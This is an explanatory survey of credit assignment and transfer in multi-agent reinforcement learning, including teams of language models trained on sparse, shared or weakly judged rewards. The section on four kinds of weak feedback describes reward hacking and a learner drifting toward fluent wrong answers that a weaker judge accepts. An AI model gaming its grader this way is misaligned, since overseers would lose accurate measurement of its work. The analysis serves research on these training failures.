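# Learning Transferable Policies from Weak Feedback in Competitive and Cooperative Multi-Agent Training

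## What it means to learn from weak feedback among other agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be programs that play a card game, robots that move boxes around a warehouse, or language models that bargain, debate or write code together. Each acts, observes what follows, and receives numbers that grade the result. Often those numbers carry little information because they come from one win or loss after a long game, one score for a whole team, or the opinion of a grader who understands the work less well than the agent that did it. Researchers want to know how much an agent can learn from such feedback, and whether what it learned still works when opponents, partners, surroundings or tasks differ from those in training.

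### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent learns how to behave. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as specifying what the agent should want, not how it should behave. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the model is called a Markov decision process.

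The agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is its rule for acting: it gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. For a language model the state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of text. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

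$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024) formulates it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

Policy gradient methods look for such a policy by nudging $\theta$ in a direction that raises the expected return. Foerster (2018), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives what is perhaps the simplest version, an algorithm named REINFORCE, whose update direction is

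$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make the chosen action more likely, and $R_t$ is the weight on that change. For example, an agent might make a single choice between left and right with equal probability, where left gives a return of 1 and right gives 0. If one parameter controls the log-odds of going left, the gradient term is 0.5 when the agent goes left and −0.5 when it goes right. Multiplying these by the returns gives 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, so the update makes left more likely.

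The agent did not need to know why left was rewarded. But its only information about the quality of its behaviour was the return $R_t$, and a trial with a return of zero did not change the agent.

### Several agents in one environment

With more than one agent the standard model is the Markov game, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 and to Michael Littman's adaptation of them to reinforcement learning in 1994. It consists of

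- a set of states $S$;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and the actions of all $N$ agents;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$.

The last part of the definition is a discount factor. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from essentially the same definition, so moving from board games to language models requires no new mathematics. Unlike in the single-agent case, agent $i$'s expected return, $J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$, depends on every agent's policy. In many games each agent also sees only part of the state, so its policy has to use the history of its own observations and actions.

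The type of game depends on how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. In a common-payoff game they are identical, as when two people carry a sofa upstairs and either both succeed or both fail. In a zero-sum game the rewards sum to zero, so with two players $r_1 = -r_2$. Table tennis is an example, since every point for one side is a point against the other. Traffic is a mixed-motive game because each driver wants to reach their own destination quickly, even at other drivers' expense, but nobody wants a collision or a blocked junction. Game theorists use the wider term "general-sum" for games with no restriction on the rewards, and *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses it to contrast such games with cooperative and zero-sum ones.

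Common-payoff games can be hard to learn even though the team could be treated as a single agent that chooses a joint action. The number of joint actions can be very large, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points to a second difficulty. The single-agent reading is correct for a central planner but false for agents that learn independently, because it preserves the best achievable value but discards which of several equally good joint actions each agent will pick. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past each other, and they succeed if both step to their own left or both to their own right, but they collide if one steps left and the other steps right.

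### Four kinds of weak feedback

Feedback can be weak because it is rare, shared by a whole team, noisy, only a proxy for the goal, or given by an evaluator less capable than the learner. These weaknesses often occur together, but they harm learning in different ways.

Rare feedback, or sparse reward, is zero on almost every step. For example, if a lock has ten two-position switches and opens for exactly one setting, an agent that sets the switches at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Until the first success, every return in the policy gradient formula is zero, so the agent has to find the reward by chance before it can learn from it. Even then, it has to work out which actions brought about the reward, a problem called credit assignment. If a chess program wins after forty moves and $\gamma$ is 1, all forty moves carry the same weight, including a blunder on move twelve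 that the opponent failed to exploit.

Shared feedback raises the same problem across agents instead of across time. Foerster describes a typical mistake in which an agent picks the best available action while a teammate is exploring, the team's return comes in below average, and the agent wrongly learns to avoid the good action. Such mistakes become more likely as the team grows. If each of 101 agents independently contributes 1 or 0 to a common score with equal probability, an agent's own choice still changes the score by 1, but the total from the other hundred varies with a standard deviation of 5, five times the effect of that choice.

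Noise can also come from the measurement itself. If a referee names the wrong winner in three games out of ten, the deserving side gets an average reward of 0.7 and the other side 0.3. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but it still has the right sign, and the errors average out over enough games. Averaging does not fix a proxy that rewards the wrong behaviour. If a call centre pays staff for short calls in the hope of quick solutions, employees may learn to hang up on customers, and more calls will only reinforce the habit. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner raises the measured reward while the performance it is meant to reflect stalls or falls.

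The last weakness is in the judge, the person or model whose verdict serves as the reward. When a judge is less able than the learner, its errors depend on what the learner produces, unlike the random errors of the careless referee. The learner can therefore shift towards outputs that trigger them. If a judge accepts 60 per cent of correct but difficult answers and 70 per cent of wrong but fluent ones, the policy gradient favours the fluent wrong answers, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge strengthens that preference. Even an unbiased weak judge scores two answers alike when both are beyond what it can check, so the learner has no reason to prefer the better one.

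When a smaller model grades a team of language models on their joint answer at the end of a long task, the feedback is rare, shared by the whole team, and given by a less capable judge. With more practice, the team eventually finds rare successes and random noise averages out, but practice cannot correct a flawed proxy or make a judge more capable.

### What changes between training and test

Transfer is improvement on situations or tasks that were not in training. Terms vary, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "transfer learning" only when the agent may practise for several episodes under the new conditions, and "zero-shot generalisation" for the stricter case in which it must cope without practice.

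Measuring generalisation requires specifying what is new to the agent. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this using a context, a variable that stays fixed during an episode and determines which version of the problem the agent faces. In a video game, the context may be the random seed that generates a level. The agent is trained on one set of contexts and tested on another.

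A self-driving car, one of their examples, shows that a context includes several different things. A wet road or fading light changes the environment, which covers both how the world responds and what the car can see of it. A new destination changes the task, because the car is now rewarded for a different outcome. Drivers in another city, who have different habits at roundabouts, are new co-players. Good performance under one of these changes is not evidence of good performance under the other two.

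Kirk and colleagues leave other agents out of their survey. They grant that one could model these agents mathematically as part of the environment's dynamics, but note that methods for handling them tend to differ because these methods exploit the fact that the variation comes from agents.

New co-players can differ in several ways. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a football camp where the coach splits the players into random teams. Teammates vary in speed and skill, and during a game a team may bring on a substitute or lose a player who is sent off. From twenty players a coach can form 15,504 different teams of five, so training can hardly cover them all, and players must often infer one another's abilities during the game.

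Mahajan and colleagues also prove that if rewards and transitions depend linearly on the players' abilities, then swapping one player changes the best return the team can reach by at most an amount proportional to that player's influence times the difference in ability. The bound compares teams that each play as well as they can, so it doesn't limit the loss from a substitute who is equally able but used to different conventions, such as receiving the pass on the other side.

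### The generalisation gap among learners

The usual measure of how much performance depends on familiar conditions is the generalisation gap. Write $c$ for a context and $J(\pi; c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it. Then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[J(\pi; c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi; c)\big]$$

The generalisation gap is the expected return over the training distribution minus the expected return over the test distribution. An agent that wins 90 per cent of its games in training and 60 per cent in testing has a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap can mislead even with a single agent. A random policy will probably do equally badly in training and testing, which gives a gap of zero, and the gap can be negative if the test contexts are easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure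 and the gap as a supplement.

The formula has a further problem when several agents learn together, because the context includes the co-players, and they change during training. After $k$ rounds, $p_{\text{train}}$ is $p_k$, a distribution that depends on what the co-players have learned by then. Suppose an agent wins 80 per cent of games against its training opponent and 60 per cent against a fixed panel of test opponents, a gap of 20 points. If the agent then stops learning but its training opponent continues until the two are level, the agent wins 50 per cent of its training games and still 60 per cent against the panel. The gap is now −10 points, even though the agent has not changed.

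Changes in the other agents also disturb learning. Researchers who use a single-agent algorithm among several agents usually justify this by treating the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán accepts that justification when the other agents are frozen, but rejects it when they are all learning at the same time. An action that once earned a high reward in a given state may later earn a low one, even though the rules haven't changed.

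Self-play, in which an agent's co-players are current or past copies of itself, is the extreme case. Two identical policies in a symmetric zero-sum game average a return of zero against each other, however skilled they are. The training half of the gap is therefore constant and doesn't measure skill, and the test half is only as informative as the chosen panel of opponents. Competitive games have a measure that doesn't require a panel.

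### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Ann and Ben each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. Ann wins 2 points from Ben if both coins are heads and 1 if both are tails. If the coins differ, Ben wins 1 point from her. The table gives Ann's winnings; Ben's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 2 | −1 |
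| **Ann: tails** | −1 | 1 |

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed set of co-players. If Ben always plays heads, Ann's best response is to play heads every time, for 2 points a round. An agent trained only against this Ben would learn that policy and have an excellent record, but it would lose a point every round if Ben played tails instead.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so nobody gains by changing alone. In this game's equilibrium, both players choose heads 40 per cent of the time. If Ann does so, she averages $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$ when Ben plays heads and $-0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$ when he plays tails, so Ben cannot push her average lower. A similar calculation shows that if Ben plays his mixture, Ann averages 0.2 whatever she plays, so 0.2 is the value of the game.

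A policy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response. If Ann tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, Ben's best response is to play tails every time, which lowers her average payoff to 0. The value of the game is 0.2, so her exploitability is 0.2. If she always plays heads, her payoff falls to −1 and her exploitability is 1.2, the highest of any policy in this game. If she plays heads 40 per cent of the time, her exploitability is zero.

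Papers define exploitability differently, so published figures need to be checked against the definition used. When both players toss fair coins, Ann's exploitability is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.3. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) would report the sum, 0.5, as the exploitability of the pair. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for learning in games, divides the sum by the number of players and would report 0.25.

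A program can compute the best response exactly in many games, but this is infeasible in very large ones. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) freezes one policy and treats it as part of the environment, so finding the best response to it becomes an ordinary single-agent problem that a second learner can be trained to solve. The amount this learner gains by exploiting the frozen policy is a lower bound on how exploitable that policy is. A stronger learner might gain more, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

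Low exploitability is a guarantee about the worst case, and a policy that has it can miss gains against a predictable opponent. If Ben always plays heads, Ann earns 0.2 a round with equilibrium play when she could earn 2.

The guarantee also holds only in two-player zero-sum games. As Foerster points out, playing one's part of a Nash equilibrium guarantees nothing in general. If the two walkers in the corridor each score 1 point for stepping to the same-named side and 0 otherwise, "both left" and "both right" are both equilibria. But a walker from one equilibrium paired with a walker from the other scores 0, even though each has learned its part perfectly. The choice of side is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if both walkers follow it. Researchers expose such mismatches through cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. In mixed-motive games, an equilibrium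 can even leave every player worse off than another outcome they could have reached together.

### Failing to act well and acting well towards the wrong end

A low return under new conditions can have two different causes. Suppose two kitchen robots earn a reward for every plate they hand to the cook, who always stood at the stove during training. In the test, a new cook works at the sink. The unfamiliar arrangement makes one robot bump into the counter and drop the plates. The other moves smoothly past the cook, sets each plate down neatly beside the stove and goes back for more. Neither robot has delivered a plate to the cook, so both have the same test return and, if they did equally well in training, the same generalisation gap.

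The clumsy robot has lost its competence, while the other is as competent as before but pursues a goal the designer never intended. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, and every plate that earned a point did reach the cook. "Take it to the cook" and "take it to the stove" scored the same in every training episode, so the feedback could not separate them. A co-player with fixed habits can easily produce such a coincidence.

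The return alone is not enough to tell which failure has occurred. One also has to score the behaviour against another goal, for instance by counting the plates at the stove.

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a related problem with the gap for agents that practise on artificially generated levels. If the generated levels drift away from the original training set, an agent can perform well on them but badly on both the original levels and the test levels, which makes the gap small. The paper classes this as misgeneralisation rather than a lack of capability, and proposes a complementary measure, the over-generalisation gap, to detect it.

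The fix depends on why a robot fails. More practice at carrying plates will help the clumsy robot, but the other one needs training episodes in which the cook walks away from the stove.

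## How a sparse or shared reward is turned into a learning signal

When a reward comes only at the end of an episode, or is shared by a whole team, the return in the policy gradient mixes the effect of one action with the effects of many others. Most credit assignment methods therefore replace the return with a number that depends more closely on that action.

### Baselines and advantages

The simplest such change is to subtract a baseline, a number $b(s_t)$ that may depend on the state but not on the chosen action:

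$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Subtracting a baseline from the return can make the updates much less noisy without changing their average. The average stays the same because the gradient terms for the different actions in a state average to zero, and they still do when all are multiplied by the same baseline. Suppose that in the earlier choice between left and right, left returns 101 and right returns 100. The gradient terms are still 0.5 and −0.5, so without a baseline the update is 50.5 after left and −50 after right. These average 0.25, but it takes about 40,000 trials for the standard error to fall to 0.25. With a baseline of 100.5, the update is 0.25 after either choice.

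A natural baseline is the state value $V(s)$, the return the current policy can expect from state $s$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict these values. A common estimate of the advantage needs only one step of experience: $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.

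Longer episodes make the noise worse. Suppose an agent makes 100 left-or-right choices per episode, with a separate parameter for each, and only the first choice affects the outcome. The episode returns 1 if that choice was left and 0 if it was right. With a baseline of 0.5, every parameter changes by 0.25 after every episode. The first always moves in the right direction, while the other 99 move up or down at random. Averaging over episodes reduces this noise, but it takes about 100 episodes for the random changes combined to become as small as the useful one. With 1,000 choices, it takes about 1,000 episodes.

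A perfect critic would remove the noise in this example. After the first choice, the state value is already 1 or 0, so with $\gamma = 1$ the estimated advantage is 0.5 or −0.5 for that choice and zero for all later ones. But the critic has to learn its predictions from the same rare rewards, and its errors bias the updates.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that episode length alone doesn't determine how much variance grows, because variance also depends on the baseline, on how the gradient terms vary together and on which episodes the policy produces. Still, episodes differ greatly in length. An answer to a school maths problem runs to 200–800 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time), while an agent that repairs software may take more than 100 turns and 500,000 tokens. Zhang also cites an experiment called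 RAGEN, in which agents with one reward per episode began repeating the same safe behaviour.

### Credit among agents

A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the noise from teammates' actions in place. The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2001, compares the team's reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken a fixed default action:

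$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the team's reward, $a$ the joint action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ the default.

For example, three agents each earn 1 if at least two of them push a crate, and the default action is to stand still. If exactly two push, the crate would not have moved had either stood still, so each pusher's difference reward is 1. If all three push, any two would have been enough, so everyone's difference reward is 0 even though the team succeeded.

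That zero is correct for each agent individually, since no single push mattered. But the agents' difference rewards don't sum to the team's reward. They total 2 when two agents push and 0 when all three do. The signal also weakens as the team becomes reliable. If each of the other two agents pushes with probability $p$, an agent's push matters with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.18 at $p = 0.9$.

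The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the team's reward into shares by averaging what each agent adds when it joins, over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. With the three pushers, whoever joins second turns failure into success. Each pusher is second in a third of the orders, so each gets one third of the reward. The number of orders grows very quickly with the size of the team, so in practice one can only sample them.

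The term $G(a_{-i}, c_i)$ does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so for that agent it is another baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. It is easy to compute when the rule is known and there is only a single step, but hard in a long episode, where one different action can change everything that follows. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that revisiting a decision in a physical environment means resetting the world, which is impractical or impossible, so learners estimate the alternative outcome instead.

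COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, makes this estimate with a critic. Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. The critic sees the full state and all agents' actions during training, though each agent later acts on its own observations alone. Agent $i$'s advantage is

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i)\big)$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's own history. The sum is the value to expect if agent $i$ drew a fresh action from its policy while everyone else acted as before, so COMA needs no default action. The table shows both measures for the crate when each agent pushes with probability 0.5.

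| Agents pushing | Team reward | Difference reward: pusher | Difference reward: idle agent | COMA advantage: pusher | COMA advantage: idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

COMA penalises an idle agent when one other agent pushes, because a second push would have been enough. But both methods change only one agent's action at a time. When nobody pushes, changing one agent's action to a push would still fail, so all the values are zero even though two simultaneous pushes would succeed. COMA also sums over every possible action, which is practical for six buttons but not for every message a language model could write.

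### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition methods learn a separate value function for each agent and train the combination to predict the team's return. Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a plain sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

At test time each agent picks the action that maximises its own $Q_i$. Because $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of the $Q_i$, these separate choices also maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so the agents don't have to communicate.

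VDN cannot represent the crate task's reward exactly. The team's reward for zero, one, two and three pushes is 0, 0, 1 and 1, but VDN sums one value per agent, so an agent's push adds the same amount whatever the others do. If all eight combinations of actions are equally common, the best fit is −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. These values are wrong, but they are still higher for pushing than for standing still, so the agents all push and earn the reward of 1.

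QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights depend on the state and cannot be negative:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_N), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The second condition makes the mixing monotonic, which means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. The crate game meets this condition because another push never lowers the reward, but the corridor game does not, because the better side for one walker depends on which side the other chooses.

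This restriction can lead a team to the wrong choice. Suppose two people each earn 1 if both lift a sofa, 0 if neither does, and −2 if only one lifts. If each lifts only one time in ten early in training, lifting earns −1.7 on average and not lifting earns −0.2. VDN's sum and the best-fitting monotonic function both rank not lifting first, so neither person lifts, even though both would earn more by lifting together. QTRAN, a method from 2019, relaxes the monotonic condition but is harder to train.

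### Reward shaping

Designers can also add other rewards, such as one for progress towards a goal. Careless additions can change what the agent learns to do. If a kitchen robot earns a point for every step towards the cook and loses nothing for stepping away, it can keep earning points by walking back and forth, without delivering a plate.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, and adds

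$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero in every final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no policy can affect it. The ranking of policies from that starting state is therefore unchanged. If the robot's potential is minus its distance from the cook and $\gamma$ is 1, a step forward earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so walking in circles earns nothing.

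The same argument applies to each agent in a game. Shaping shifts the agent's return by a constant, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. But it can affect which equilibrium the learners reach, and two teams with different potentials may learn different conventions. The designer also must know the task well enough to choose a useful potential. DeepMind used an evolutionary search to tune the internal rewards of its Quake agents.

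### Finding the first success

If no episode ever succeeds, baselines and counterfactuals have no reward to distribute. Other agents can help here by exploring as well. Shared Experience Actor-Critic, or SEAC (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020), lets each agent learn from its teammates' experience as well as its own. Agent $i$ minimises the policy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\hat A_i(o_i,a_i)\log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid o_k)}\, \hat A_i(o_k,a_k) \log \pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)$$

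where $o_k$ is what agent $k$ observed and $\lambda$ sets how much the others' experience counts. The fraction corrects for the fact that agent $k$ chose the action, not agent $i$. If one of four warehouse robots stumbles on a delivery, all four can learn from it.

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC in sparse-reward games and found that agents learned faster and reached higher final returns than agents that learned only from their own experience. In some of the harder games, only the agents that shared experience learned the task. SEAC gives every agent more examples of success, but it does not identify whose action earned a team reward. Sharing makes sense only when the agents have interchangeable roles, since a goalkeeper, for example, gains little from treating a striker's shots as its own.

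*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) tests a setting in which models share only their rewards. Each model trains on its own answers, but its advantages also depend on the rewards its peers earned on the same prompt. If a peer finds a much better answer, the model's own answers get less credit. Because only scores pass between models, they don't need to divide text into tokens in the same way. But a model that keeps failing receives only its peers' higher scores, not the answers that earned them.

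In competitive experience replay (Liu, Trott, Socher and Xiong, 2019), two agents learn the same task, such as steering a simulated ant through a maze, with a reward only for reaching the goal. When replaying stored experience, the method subtracts reward from the first agent for states that the second also reached, and adds reward to the second for reaching states the first had visited. This encourages the first agent to go somewhere new and the second to follow. Liu and colleagues reported faster learning and better final performance in mazes and on robot-arm tasks. These extra rewards are not potential-based, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover them.

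### Hidden gifts

It is hard to assign credit for a helpful action that other agents don't see. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task around such an action. Two agents move on a four-by-four grid, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, the agent that finds the key first must use it and then drop it for the other. The other agent may find the key on the floor without knowing that anyone left it there.

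Malenfant and Richards tried nine algorithms, including COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. They also tested versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. In the first experiment, agents trained with any of the algorithms opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN stopped dropping the key. The PPO agents still learned to open their own doors, and PPO solved a single-agent version of the task, so the difficulty was not in finding and using a key.

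Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Adding each agent's last action to its own observations helped only plain actor-critic agents that learned independently. These agents then opened both doors far more often than chance, probably because their recurrent networks could retain information about a key drop until the later reward. COMA, QMIX and multi-agent PPO still failed with the same information. Malenfant and Richards suspect that PPO's limit on each update is part of the reason, but they have not confirmed this.

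The successful agents varied a lot from one run to the next, so Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the policy gradient. They derived it by accounting for changes in the other agent's policy. In its simplest form, each agent computes an extra update from the collective part of its return, scaled by the log-probability of its own final action. The correction reduced the variance and required no access to the other agent's policy. However, it requires knowing how the reward divides into individual and collective parts, and the derivation assumes that the episode succeeded.

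They also tried shaping the reward. A bonus for the first key drop after opening a door made learning faster. A penalty for every step an agent kept the key after opening its door was meant to encourage the same behaviour, but the agents mostly learned to avoid the key. The penalty was not potential-based, and an agent could avoid it by never picking up the key. Removing the individual rewards, leaving only the reward for the shared goal, also severely reduced success.

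The grid results show that a method designed for team credit can do worse than independent learners when its inputs omit the action that deserves the credit. One small grid with two agents is not enough to tell how these algorithms would rank in other environments.

### Teams of language models

Many teams of language models learn without a critic, through group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The system attempts the same problem $G$ times and compares each reward with the group's average:

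$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, nobody learns anything.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, apply this to whole teams and make no attempt to separate the members. Four copies of a small language model work at the same time and can message one another, and every token from every member gets the team's advantage. Behaviour that is common to successful and failed teams cancels out on average. The reward is

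$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent finds the right answer and 0 otherwise. Failed teams pay nothing for the tokens they use, because charging them would reward giving up early.

In one task, each agent holds a number and the team must list them all in order, which gets harder as the team grows. If each transfer of a number works with probability 0.95, one agent collects all the others' numbers 86 per cent of the time in a team of four, but only 46 per cent of the time in a team of sixteen. Jha and colleagues report that teams of eight, twice the size used in training, solved over 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest baseline, so the baseline can have solved at most 4 per cent of them. In a second task, the agents search a maze of rooms, and teams that communicated beat the same number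 of independent searchers by up to 9.4 percentage points.

So a single shared advantage can be enough to teach cooperation. Jha and colleagues also tried rewarding each agent only for its own success, which undermined cooperation. They did not compare the shared advantage with counterfactual credit for each agent, so their results do not show whether finer credit would have worked better.

Methods for training teams whose members do different jobs often compute a separate advantage for each role. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), one model plans a web task by breaking it into parts, and another carries out each plan several times. The second model's attempts are compared only with other attempts under the same plan. Suppose plan X leads to three successes in four attempts and plan Y to one. A success under Y then earns an advantage of about 1.7 and a success under X about 0.6, because success is rarer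 under Y. The planning model gets credit for the difference between the plans. Its update is an unbiased gradient estimate, up to a positive scale, only if the designer omits the division by the standard deviation.

A main agent may call a helper once in one run and five times in the next. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) gives main agents and helpers separate training objectives and adjusts each run to the same number of helper calls so that the runs fit into one batch. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) gives the main agent the team's advantage and uses a judge to estimate what each helper contributed. The judge does not see the final answer or whether it was correct, and a helper whose contribution is unclear gets zero credit. Helpers get their own feedback this way, but any mistakes the judge makes affect their training.

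Zhang describes several other ways of dividing credit. Dr. MAS normalises advantages separately for each agent, because a shared average can make training unstable when roles earn very different rewards. SPIRAL, which trains a language model by having it play games against itself, keeps a separate baseline for each role for a similar reason. SHARP estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets of the team and reports an average improvement of 14.1 per cent over other multi-agent methods. Zhang cautions against ranking these results, because the tasks, models and budgets differ.

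### Credit by replay

A text conversation can be rewound more easily than a football match. Chen and colleagues use this in a method called C3. It stops at one message, samples alternatives from the same agent, lets the rest of the team finish from each of them, and compares the average rewards:

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - b_{-j}$$

Here $\hat Q_j$ is the average reward after alternative $j$, and $b_{-j}$ is the average reward after the other alternatives. If one plan leads to a correct answer 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. COMA uses a critic to predict such differences, while C3 runs the alternatives and observes the rewards.

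Chen and colleagues call this credit exact, meaning that only sampling error remains. This requires the record to contain everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks. For example, restoring the text does not undo an agent's changes to a database. Zhang shows that when such state is hidden, it may be impossible to tell from the text, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or harmed.

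One way to judge a message is to delete it and see how the team does without it, which is the difference reward with silence as the default. Chen and colleagues prove that this can introduce a bias that more trials do not remove, because the agents downstream receive an input that the team would not normally produce. The bias is the same for every alternative message at that point, so they are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between different agents may be wrong.

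To test C3, Chen and colleagues used two language models, one to plan the solution to a maths problem and one to solve it. They ranked alternative plans using four continuations of each, then compared this ranking with one based on 16 new continuations of each. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between rankings from two separate sets of 16. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29.

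The ranking becomes less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each first message into two halves and checked whether both gave the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but the real differences between first messages shrank by a factor of about 25, because the first agent in the long chain only restates the problem.

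C3 also helped in training. With answers limited to 512 tokens and the same number of attempts per problem for each method, it reached 82.8 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems. MAGRPO, which gives every message in an attempt the same group-relative advantage, reached 74.5, and multi-agent PPO with a critic reached 69.3. The gap was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens, where the untrained model already scored 88.5, multi-agent PPO reached 88.9 and C3 reached 89.5. MAGRPO reached 89.0 before its training collapsed. Part of C3's advantage at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into a short answer. At the 2,048-token limit, C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than multi-agent PPO because it reuses the conversation up to the point of each replay.

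Zhang (2026) collected 84 works up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Only two of them assign credit to individual messages, and only C3 explicitly estimates what a different message would have led to.

### Credit assignment and transfer

C3's gains extend beyond the training problems, since MATH500 contains none of them. On two easier sets, GSM8K and the Chinese-language CMATH, C3 and MAGRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other in the short-answer setting, but both scored above 93 per cent, so there was little room for a difference. In all these tests the planner and solver had trained together. Jha and colleagues changed the size of the team, but its members were still copies of one policy. Malenfant and Richards measured success with the partner from training. None of these experiments includes cross-play, so they do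 not show whether better credit assignment helps agents work with partners they did not train with.

There is little theoretical reason to expect a baseline to improve transfer. A correct baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, and nothing in that update favours actions that work with other teammates. Less noise may still let a team find a better policy within its training budget, and that policy may also do better on new problems.

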